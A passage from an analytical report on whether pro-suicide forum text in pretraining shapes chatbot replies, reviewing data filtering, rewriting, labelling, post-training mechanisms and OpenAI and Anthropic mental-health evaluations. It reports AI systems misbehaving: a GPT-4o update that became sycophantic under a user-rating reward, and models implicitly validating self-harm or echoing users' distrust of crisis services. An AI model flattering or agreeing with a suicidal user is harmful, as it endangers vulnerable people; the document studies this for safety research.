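
An ordinary keyword search found the correct sentences every time for "himself" and similar words. When one influence method was used on facts learned from Wikipedia, two thirds of its top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. If the same happened with a reply about suicide, the top documents might share only its topic, and many would probably be prevention pages.

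Community rhetoric would be harder to isolate in training data than grammar or facts. Sindlinger and colleagues assume that particular training examples carry the property being studied and that a filter can isolate them. But the argument that people have a right to end their lives also appears in philosophy, fiction and debates about assisted dying, so a filter for forum posts will not isolate it. Even for facts, among those the data mentioned often enough, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on one dataset only from 18.8% to 15.1%.

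*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting training data. High scores are still useful for deciding which text to leave out of a retraining experiment, but they don't prove that the text caused a reply.

### A matched experiment

Retraining is a direct way to test the causal question, but the computing time it takes depends on the size of the model. Repeating all of Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 20,000 for each of Tice and colleagues' models. Very small models need little computing time, but they may write too poorly to imitate any community well.

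An experiment that could settle whether forum text causes such replies would have five steps:

1. Assemble general web text and a fixed amount of support-forum text. Search both for copies of posts from the chosen pro-suicide forums, and remove them.
2. Train one group of models on this data plus the pro-suicide forum text. Train another group on the same data plus an equal amount of text from forums about unrelated subjects.
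3. Give all the models the same post-training, and keep the base versions for comparison.
4. Send every model the same messages. Some should express distress alone, some should combine distress with the forums' arguments, and some should be about everyday matters.
5. Have coders who don't know which model wrote each reply record its speech acts and the features that the user had not introduced.

Both groups of models must be trained on the same support-forum text because it shows how people write in despair and how others try to help them. If researchers removed everything about suicide from one group's data, those models might reply badly only because they were trained on too little text about the subject. The unrelated forum text keeps the total amount of data and the share of conversational text equal between the groups.

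Each group should contain several models, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition and list this as a limitation.

The experiment would also need about 23,500 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if forum text raised the rate of harmful replies from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It would need more to account for variation between training runs.

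They could avoid waiting for rare events by adapting the way Sindlinger and colleagues compare pairs of sentences. For each message, they would prepare one reply that approves of suicide and one that supports the person, and compute

D = ln P(approving reply | message) − ln P(supportive reply | message)

If D were consistently higher in the models trained on pro-suicide forum text, that text would have made approval relatively more likely. Measuring D takes much less work than collecting thousands of replies, and it doesn't require the models to generate anything harmful. However, D could rise without any visible change in the replies users receive, so researchers would still need to collect some.

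The different kinds of message would help explain the result. If the groups differed even when the message expressed only distress, distress alone would bring out what the models had learned from the forums. If they differed only when the message also contained the forums' arguments, the user would have to supply part of the rhetoric first. If both groups produced replies approving of suicide equally often, the models must have learned to do so from something other than the forum text.

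## What filtering pretraining data removes and costs

Filtering can probably keep a model from learning many details of suicide methods, but it is less reliable at stopping a model from expressing approval of suicide. Most filters also discard some writing that helps people, such as replies on support forums, accounts of recovery and clinical guidance. Developers can block whole websites, drop pages that contain certain words, use a classifier to screen each page, rewrite harmful pages, or keep them with a warning label.

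### Blocking sites and matching words

Blocking by address suits pro-suicide forums fairly well because a single site can hold hundreds of thousands of posts, and one blocklist entry keeps them all out. It takes almost no computing time and doesn't affect support forums or clinical websites unless somebody lists them by mistake. But it also removes the recovery section of any forum that has one, and it misses posts quoted on other sites. Forums also change addresses, and developers can hardly publish an up-to-date list, since people could use it to find the forums.

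Keyword filters catch copies on other sites, but they also remove a lot of harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a keyword filter to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and the filter flagged any page with at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining data. In a smaller dataset for the last stage of training, the keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a classifier review the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier classed nearly half of the matches as harmless.

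A keyword filter for suicide would probably do worse, because the topical and toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues distinguish share much of their vocabulary. Forum members also often use euphemisms where clinical pages use direct terms, so the filter could remove a treatment guideline and keep a post that wishes someone a peaceful death.

### What a classifier counts as unsafe

A classifier can in principle separate promotion from discussion, but whether it does depends largely on the instructions used to label its training data. Maini and colleagues grade web pages from 0 to 5 using a written rubric, which GPT-4o mini applied to the examples used to develop and test the classifiers. The table shows parts of the rubric that are relevant to writing about suicide, and what the researchers did with pages at each score.

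| What the page contains | Score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unsafe | 0 | Kept |
| A casual mention of a stressful topic | 1 | Rewritten with context |
| Mild medical advice without professional endorsement | 2 | Rewritten with context |
| A brief mention of self-harm | 3 | Rewritten with context |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 4 | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |
| Instructions for harmful actions | 5 | Turned into a refusal and a moral lesson |

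Under this rubric, a crisis line's leaflet that mentions self-harm scores 3, one point below text that encourages it. A developer who kept only pages that score 0 would lose nearly all support, recovery and clinical writing on self-harm. Removing only pages that score 4 or 5 would keep most of that writing, but could also keep a forum reply that treats death as a reasonable choice without openly encouraging it.

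Classifiers also make mistakes that no rubric would justify. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm", apparently because the article opened with a joke about the Earth burning up. Maini and colleagues picked a different model, but combined it with a second classifier and used the higher of the two scores to let through as little harmful text as possible. This makes false alarms more common.

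*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit of pretraining filters, illustrates the harm such false alarms can do. One annotator wanted to keep a practical health text because people with the condition would otherwise lose information. The audit also cites research showing that online platforms remove harm-reduction speech while leaving up advertising for drugs. Pretraining filters could easily remove advice on coping with self-harm more safely.

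### Adding toxic text on purpose

Removing harmful text may also make a model harder to correct later. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) examined what happens when developers also try to make the model less toxic.

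The researchers mixed C4 with posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The resulting datasets contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. For each mixture, they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, twice from different random starting points.

Their hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. If it represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

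E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as another direction or exactly the opposite way. Changing a highly entangled concept also changes unrelated ones. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features rare in the training data were more entangled. Adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement towards the average of about 0.8.

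Results from the larger models fit this idea. Li and colleagues trained probes on each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads, which are small components of the model, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. In the model trained on 25% 4chan text, average accuracy was only about one point higher than in the model trained without any, but more heads had very high accuracy. Those heads matter for steering because the researchers steered only the 30 heads they selected.

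The next table compares models trained on C4 alone with models trained on 10% 4chan text. An automated rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100. A rise in loss on ordinary web text means that a treatment made the model worse at predicting that text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
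| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model, but it was less toxic than the C4 model after every treatment. The most convincing comparison is that weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the C4 model, while raising loss much less. The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubled perplexity. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

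When 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the pretraining data, steered models became more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues describe 25% as exaggerated and don't recommend it.

These results are decent evidence about toxicity in small models but weak evidence about approval of suicide. The toxicity tests mostly measure hostile language, much of it aimed at demographic groups, whereas pro-suicide forums are often polite. A model could score close to zero on these tests and still tell a desperate person that suicide is their own decision. The 4chan posts also made up a far larger share of the data than pro-suicide text does in any known dataset, so such a small amount of forum text may not produce the benefit.

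The probing result suggests that removing all pro-suicide posts from a chatbot's pretraining data may make the model worse at recognising such rhetoric when a user repeats it. Developers could partly compensate by training a separate classifier on the posts. This evidence doesn't justify adding such posts to the pretraining data.

### Removing text compared with explaining it

Maini and colleagues also found that removal alone can backfire. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data, then gave them all the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, nearly all the models refused almost everything. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

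| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that score 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above, plus warning labels | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small and could be partly due to chance. The later improvements are much larger, and they are easier to explain because the refusal dialogues gave the models practice at almost exactly what the test measures.

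The filtered model averaged 42.7% across nine standard tests of science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, compared with 42.8% for the unfiltered model. None of these tests measures how well a model talks with somebody in distress, so a developer could discard most of the web's writing on recovery and see no change in the scores.

The safety test has a similar gap. It counts how often a model carries out a harmful request, but someone who says that life is not worth living may not be requesting anything, so the test could miss a model that agrees with them.

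To make the refusal dialogues, a language model turned each harmful page into a conversation in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. This works for a page of instructions, but if the page is a post by someone who wants to die, the dialogue could teach a model trained on it to treat a confession as an improper request. The instructions for this step list physical harm among the kinds of request to refuse but don't mention suicide or distress.

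### Rewriting the text

Rewriting keeps information that a filter would throw away. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as material for middle-school pupils, in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. The model had to keep the main ideas, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

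A clinical guideline rewritten for children might remain reasonably useful, although it would lose technical detail. Support and recovery writing would lose more, because much of its value lies in how one person who has felt suicidal speaks to another, and a lesson about the importance of support doesn't demonstrate that. A model would learn facts about comforting people from the rewritten page, but little about how to do it.

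Other methods try to change the text as little as possible. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the rewrite closest to the original that meets some requirement, such as containing no insults. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, which lowered their average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. A smaller model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals.

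The fine-tuned model had also picked up some of the posters' manner. When Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini to identify machine-written replies, it missed 31% of this model's replies, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. Keeping the posters' manner would be better than turning everything into lessons when the source is recovery writing. But the result also suggests that a light rewrite of a pro-suicide forum could remove the worst sentences and keep the register.

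Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hate speech in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on the hate speech, so that it would assign high probabilities to toxic words.
2. A larger model rewrote each text. At every token, the software lowered the scores of words that the small model favoured much more strongly than the larger one did.
3. The software produced several versions and kept the one with the highest combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

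They then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text and had each one continue a set of prompts 25 times. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of hate speech covered by the rewriting, and from 40% to 19% on other kinds. Its output also became more repetitive, as the share of distinct words fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can weaken tone, style, sarcasm and emotional intensity. They didn't train a model from scratch on rewritten data, so the effect on pretraining remains unknown.

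The third step shows why this approach transfers poorly to pro-suicide text. The score for a rewrite y of an original a is

score = λ × (1 − toxicity of y) + (1 − λ) × similarity of a and y

with λ set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm post in favour of suicide has a toxicity of 0.02 because it insults nobody. A nearly identical copy with a similarity of 0.99 scores 0.985. A version that questions the post's argument might be just as polite but have a similarity of 0.80, and it scores 0.89. The software would keep the copy.

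A classifier that recognised approval of suicide would fix the first half of the formula but not the second. Hate speech often contains a point that its author could have made without the abuse, so a rewrite can keep the point and drop the abuse. In a post that argues for suicide, the point itself is harmful, so any rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the harm. Adding context, as Maini and colleagues did, makes more sense for such posts, despite the effect it would have on recovery writing.

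Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third as much as a full training run on the same data, Jiang and colleagues estimate. Developers can reuse the rewritten data, though, and smaller models can do some of the rewriting.

### Keeping the text with a label

Labeling leaves the wording of the training text unchanged and adds information about what kind of text it is. Li and colleagues tested two labeling methods for comparison. One attached a toxicity score to every training passage, so users could ask for output with a score of zero. The other added a plain sentence stating whether the passage was toxic. On the prompts about demographic groups, these methods reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively. On the second set of prompts, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

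Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at random places in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length. The trained model can then predict when the warning would come next. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability. After the maths training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests when the researchers had introduced the token only after pretraining, compared with about 8% when they had included it from the start.

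Labelling preserves support and recovery text better than any other option except a careful blocklist, but the labels have to be accurate. If recovery posts carry the warning because they mention self-harm, the search procedure will steer the model away from similar sentences. The model might then avoid the subject of suicide altogether, even though a person in crisis may need it to ask about suicide directly. Separate labels for text that discusses suicide and text that promotes it could prevent this, but nobody appears to have tested them.

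### Removing knowledge and removing attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues got far better results from filtering than Maini and colleagues did. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with the documents their biology filters caught and others without. In the harder of two tests, where a model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions related to biological weapons. Their general abilities did not appear to decline, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

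The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. That is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that others had less success because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. In their view, specialist knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never trained on them can't easily work it out. Toxicity, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can develop it from many kinds of text. They support this by showing that Maini and colleagues' filtered models did not consistently resist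 fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, but the studies also differ in model size, filters and tests.

Filtering seems able to change a model's attitudes somewhat, since Tice and colleagues' base model made fewer bad choices when trained without most of the text about AI. However, this required removing nearly everything on the subject.

None of these researchers studied pro-suicide forums, so applying the distinction here is an inference. Information about methods looks like knowledge in this sense, since it consists of specific facts. If so, filtering could greatly reduce a model's ability to give the practical help that is common on pro-suicide forums. But some of the same facts appear in medical and toxicology texts, so a filter strict enough to work could also remove information that clinicians and worried relatives need. A chatbot that can search the web could also look up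 what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the missing biology when the prompt contained it.

Rhetoric looks more like a propensity than knowledge. Even without text from pro-suicide forums, a model can learn that people value autonomy, that suffering is bad and that friends should be understanding, and it can assemble an argument for suicide from those ideas. O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of good specialist text to hinder anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model, since the biology dataset they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000. Arguments for suicide are freely available in philosophy and fiction, so cost would not hinder someone trying to restore the rhetoric.

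If this is right, a model trained without pro-suicide forums would give less accurate practical help but approve of a user's plan about as often as a model trained with them. An experiment with matched models could test this by counting the two kinds of reply separately.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

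Two technical reports suggest that self-harm is still not a main target of data filtering. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open models, lists the promotion of suicide among the content that its safety policies aim to prevent. But the data filtering it describes is for personal information and other sensitive data, and the safety policies rely on measures during training and on later evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, describes filters for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material and for personal data, and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

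Quality filters probably affect forum text more than any of the other filters do. After removing duplicates, Reflection had about 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. A quality classifier and rules about the form of a page reduced this to 6.7 trillion, or 14%. The best pages then appeared up to about twice in training.

Such filters can accidentally remove a lot of useful text. Reflection found that a standard set of rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens in its curated technical web data, so it wrote separate rules to keep them. It describes no similar exception for support forums. The filters are likely to treat a desperate post full of spelling mistakes, and the short, kind reply beneath it, as poor writing, but they may keep a polished essay defending suicide.

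Even a carefully filtered model can pick up harmful behaviour later from fine-tuning data that looks ordinary. Ye and colleagues found that machine learning researchers correctly predicted the side effects of such data only 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

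## What post-training removes and what remains

Because filters let some harmful text through, developers rely heavily on post-training to keep such text out of a chatbot's replies. When recent models answer a single message about suicide or self-harm, nearly all their replies meet their developers' standards. They fall short far more often in long conversations. In at least one small model, post-training also left the components that produce toxic text intact.

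GPT-4, released in 2023, is an early example of what post-training changes. Henderson and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety team found early versions readily answered harmful requests, including one about self-harm. OpenAI had already trained the early model to follow instructions, so post-training was part of the reason the harmful answers were so easy to get. OpenAI then trained the released version to decline such requests. But these were direct requests for practical information, so they don't show how either version would have replied to someone in despair who made no request.

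### What each kind of training changes

Training on example answers makes similar replies more probable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health. A model trained on such replies will more often acknowledge the person's feelings, ask whether they are safe and suggest help. But the examples are all good replies, so training on them makes a bad reply, such as one that treats suicide as the user's own decision, less probable only by making other replies more probable.

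Preference training can target that reply directly. Suppose two replies are equally kind and both include a crisis line, but only the first agrees that nothing can help the user. Training makes agreeing less likely if raters prefer the second reply, but more likely if they prefer the first because it feels more understanding.

Reward training covers situations nobody wrote an example for, but it improves only what the score measures. Scoring each reply separately could miss a conversation that gets slightly worse with every turn.

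Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that preference training suppressed malice and sycophancy in OLMo-3 more than the other two stages did, but none of the three removed them.

### Toxic components that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what preference training does inside GPT2-medium, a model with 24 layers. Part of each layer adds up 4,096 vectors, each with its own strength:

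output = sum over i of mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the model's representation of the text so far. The vector vᵢ makes certain words more probable, and kᵢ determines when. The strength mᵢ is high if x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, and otherwise the function f keeps mᵢ close to zero.

To find the components that produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 labelled comments, and it distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then looked for vectors vᵢ that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Most of the closest matches promote swear words, insults or sexual terms.

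For the preference training, they took sentences from Wikipedia and made two continuations of each, an ordinary one and one that software had steered towards toxicity. They prepared 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Their method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the current model's probability for the ordinary continuation divided by the original model's probability for it. N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the ordinary continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one.

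| Version of GPT2-medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, with one toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After preference training, with seven toxic components made easier to activate | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The toxicity scores come from an automated tool and cover 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text.

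Preference training more than halved toxicity while barely changing the model's parameters. Each set of parameters, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers together shifted x away from the directions that activate the toxic components, so those components activated less.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for this account. Lee and colleagues returned toxicity to its original level by making seven components easier to activate, without any new training text, so the model had kept the ability to write toxic text.

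They suspect that so little changed because the training method penalises departures from the original model. Another team fine-tuned a model without such a penalty and found larger changes, concentrated in the late layers. Other kinds of post-training might therefore leave different things behind.

GPT2-medium is also tiny by current standards, and nobody had trained it to be an assistant. A more serious limitation for this subject is that the toxicity consists largely of offensive words. A reply that approves of suicide can use the same words as one that doesn't, so the approval may not depend on a few components that researchers could find this way.

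Research on larger models is consistent with the idea that post-training mostly hides knowledge, though it didn't test the mechanism. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data withstood much more further training than safeguards added after pretraining.

If forum rhetoric also survives post-training, a chatbot's safety depends on which conversations trigger that rhetoric. The training pairs taught the model to avoid harmful replies to prompts somewhat like those in the training data. A long conversation with an increasingly desperate user may not resemble anything in that data. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test long conversations separately from single messages.

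### OpenAI's measurements

In October 2025, OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT had used since 15 August with an update released on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had contributed to the work. The company reported three results for suicide and self-harm:

- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders judged 91% of the updated model's replies to comply fully with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77%.
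- Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, in a comparison with a sample size of 630.
- In real use, OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies that didn't fully comply had fallen by 65%.

The first result means failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate from real use. None of these figures gives the failure rate that ordinary users face, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 per million users, so even a low failure rate would affect many people.

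Tests like these can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its evaluations around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling ideally. A model will score badly on a test made from its own failures, and a replacement that fails just as often on other conversations will still score higher. The problem is probably worst for the new test on delusions and mania, where the score rose from 27% to 93%. The clinicians' comparison is less affected if its conversations weren't chosen specifically because GPT-4o had failed on them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they were.

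The addendum also reports a narrower measure, the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. That share rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions.

OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It based the test on real situations and again chose difficult ones. However, the results it plots are for conversations in which the user asks for instructions, so they mostly show whether the model keeps withholding them and don't show whether it starts to agree with the user's reasons for wanting to die.

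OpenAI's more recent reports focus more on conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a mental-health test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists both that test and a separate MentalHealthBench.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published test results on suicide and self-harm in December 2025. It ran the tests without a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately.

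| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, in which they described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. Older Claude models had written the replies, and some were poor. The newer model had to continue the conversations as though it had written those replies itself, which makes it harder to change direction.

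Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages but failed in nearly two thirds of the continued conversations, so testing only single messages would have missed the problem.

The same test is also evidence of whether an assistant keeps its own voice through many turns that suggest a different speaker. Opus 4.5 mostly did, so later training can fix much of the problem. But the earlier replies came from other versions of Claude, and even the worst were probably still far from the rhetoric of a pro-suicide forum.

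Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) has newer figures. Company experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
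|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The gap between single messages and conversations exists partly because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. If a conversation has 15 replies and each is appropriate 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, the model would get through the whole conversation without a mistake 0.993¹⁵ ≈ 90% of the time. For that to fall to 60%, the failure rate per reply would have to rise from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 30. So the number of replies alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The simulated users may be harder to answer well than the single messages, or the model may get worse as the conversation goes on.

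The conversation test is small. If the 14-point margin around 60% is a 95% confidence interval, it corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. The differences between the four models without a system prompt could easily be due to chance.

Opus 4.5 scored 86% in 2025 and Opus 5 scored 69% in 2026, but these scores alone don't show that Claude got worse, because Anthropic regularly revises its tests and the later one may be harder. Anthropic did report some regressions in how Fable 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm when that model came out in June 2026. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed replies than it should in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, describes that model's mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

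### Protection outside the network

Fable 5.1's failure rate in conversations fell from 40% to 6% when it was given the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so much of the protection that claude.ai users get in long conversations comes from the system prompt.

This fits the idea that a model treats its context as evidence about who is speaking. The instructions describe a careful assistant, which makes replies from such an assistant more probable. This also means post-training alone didn't make those replies reliable. Companies that build products on Claude don't get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

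Both companies have built other protections around their models. Claude.ai runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with crisis services. OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. In 2026, OpenAI also described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT track signs of risk that become clear only over time. These might help with the problem Peart and colleagues found, where models overlooked signs of distress spread over a conversation.

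A crisis banner or a redirected conversation may protect a user, but neither changes what the original model learned. Researchers should therefore test the model without these safeguards to learn what post-training removed, and test the finished product to learn what users experience.

### Whether the tests look for rhetoric

Developers write the standards for their own models. OpenAI uses detailed guides to desirable and undesirable replies, which outside clinicians review. Anthropic defines an appropriate answer using human preference data and its own view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

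When several clinicians rated the same replies for OpenAI, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore shows how closely a model follows OpenAI's guide, but some clinicians would presumably reject replies that the guide accepts.

The next table considers a reply that gives no practical information but quietly treats suicide as a reasonable choice.

| Developer's test | What counts as a failure | Could the reply pass? |
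|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy checks | Content that OpenAI's policies disallow | Yes, unless the policy covers approval |
| OpenAI, long conversations about instructions | Unsafe replies to someone who asks for instructions | Quite possibly |
| OpenAI, difficult self-harm conversations | Any departure from OpenAI's guide | Probably not, if graders notice the approval |
| Anthropic, single messages | Replies that facilitate harm | Possibly |
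| Anthropic, conversations | Breaking a rubric for the whole conversation | Probably not, if graders notice the approval |

None of these tests has a separate score for presenting death as a solution, treating suicide as a right or expressing distrust of people who try to help. A model that refused more requests for instructions but approved of suicide just as often would get a higher overall score.

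Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about a later OpenAI model in *GPT 5.5*, a review of its system card. He observes that the measures for self-harm and mental health only check whether the model violated a policy, and he finds no improvement on them.

Anthropic's experts came closer to looking for rhetoric when they read Fable 5.1's conversations. They noticed that the model tended to validate self-harm implicitly by acknowledging that it can relieve difficult feelings. It also sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help and slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Every such reply they found also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, but Anthropic still considers the remarks undesirable.

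These are mild forms of two features of the communities' writing, normalisation and distrust of intervention. They are among the clearest examples of either in a current model, and that model scored 99.3% on single messages. The replies would probably have passed an automated check for refusals, crisis lines or method information.

These remarks are still poor evidence that Fable 5.1 learned from pro-self-harm forums, since clinical and recovery writing contains similar ones and the user may have raised the idea first. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, even when users make that claim. This suggests that agreement with the user was at least part of the problem.

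The reviewers also found improvements. Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and it distinguished them from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent. In conversations about eating disorders, it was less likely to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. When users described severely restricting their food, it still tended to calculate calorie figures, mostly to persuade them to eat more. Anthropic wants it to give fewer of these figures.

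Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, reached a harsher verdict, concluding that Claude is not safe or reliable for teenagers who want mental-health support. It tested Claude with accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and it held firm when they pushed back. Common Sense Media still objected that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to other people.

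### A fault that training added

Post-training can also make replies worse. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become far too agreeable. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the rewards that kept sycophancy in check.

In a made-up example of how this can happen, an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

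| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours honesty at the lower weight and flattery at the higher one, although the two replies and the pretraining data are the same in both cases.

Such a model could agree with a suicidal user in language that resembles a forum reply, whatever its pretraining data contained. But the April update was available too briefly to account for all the harmful replies in the chat logs and lawsuits that involve GPT-4o.

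Anthropic's results from December 2025 show a similar trade-off. Another test measured how often models corrected course in older conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus.

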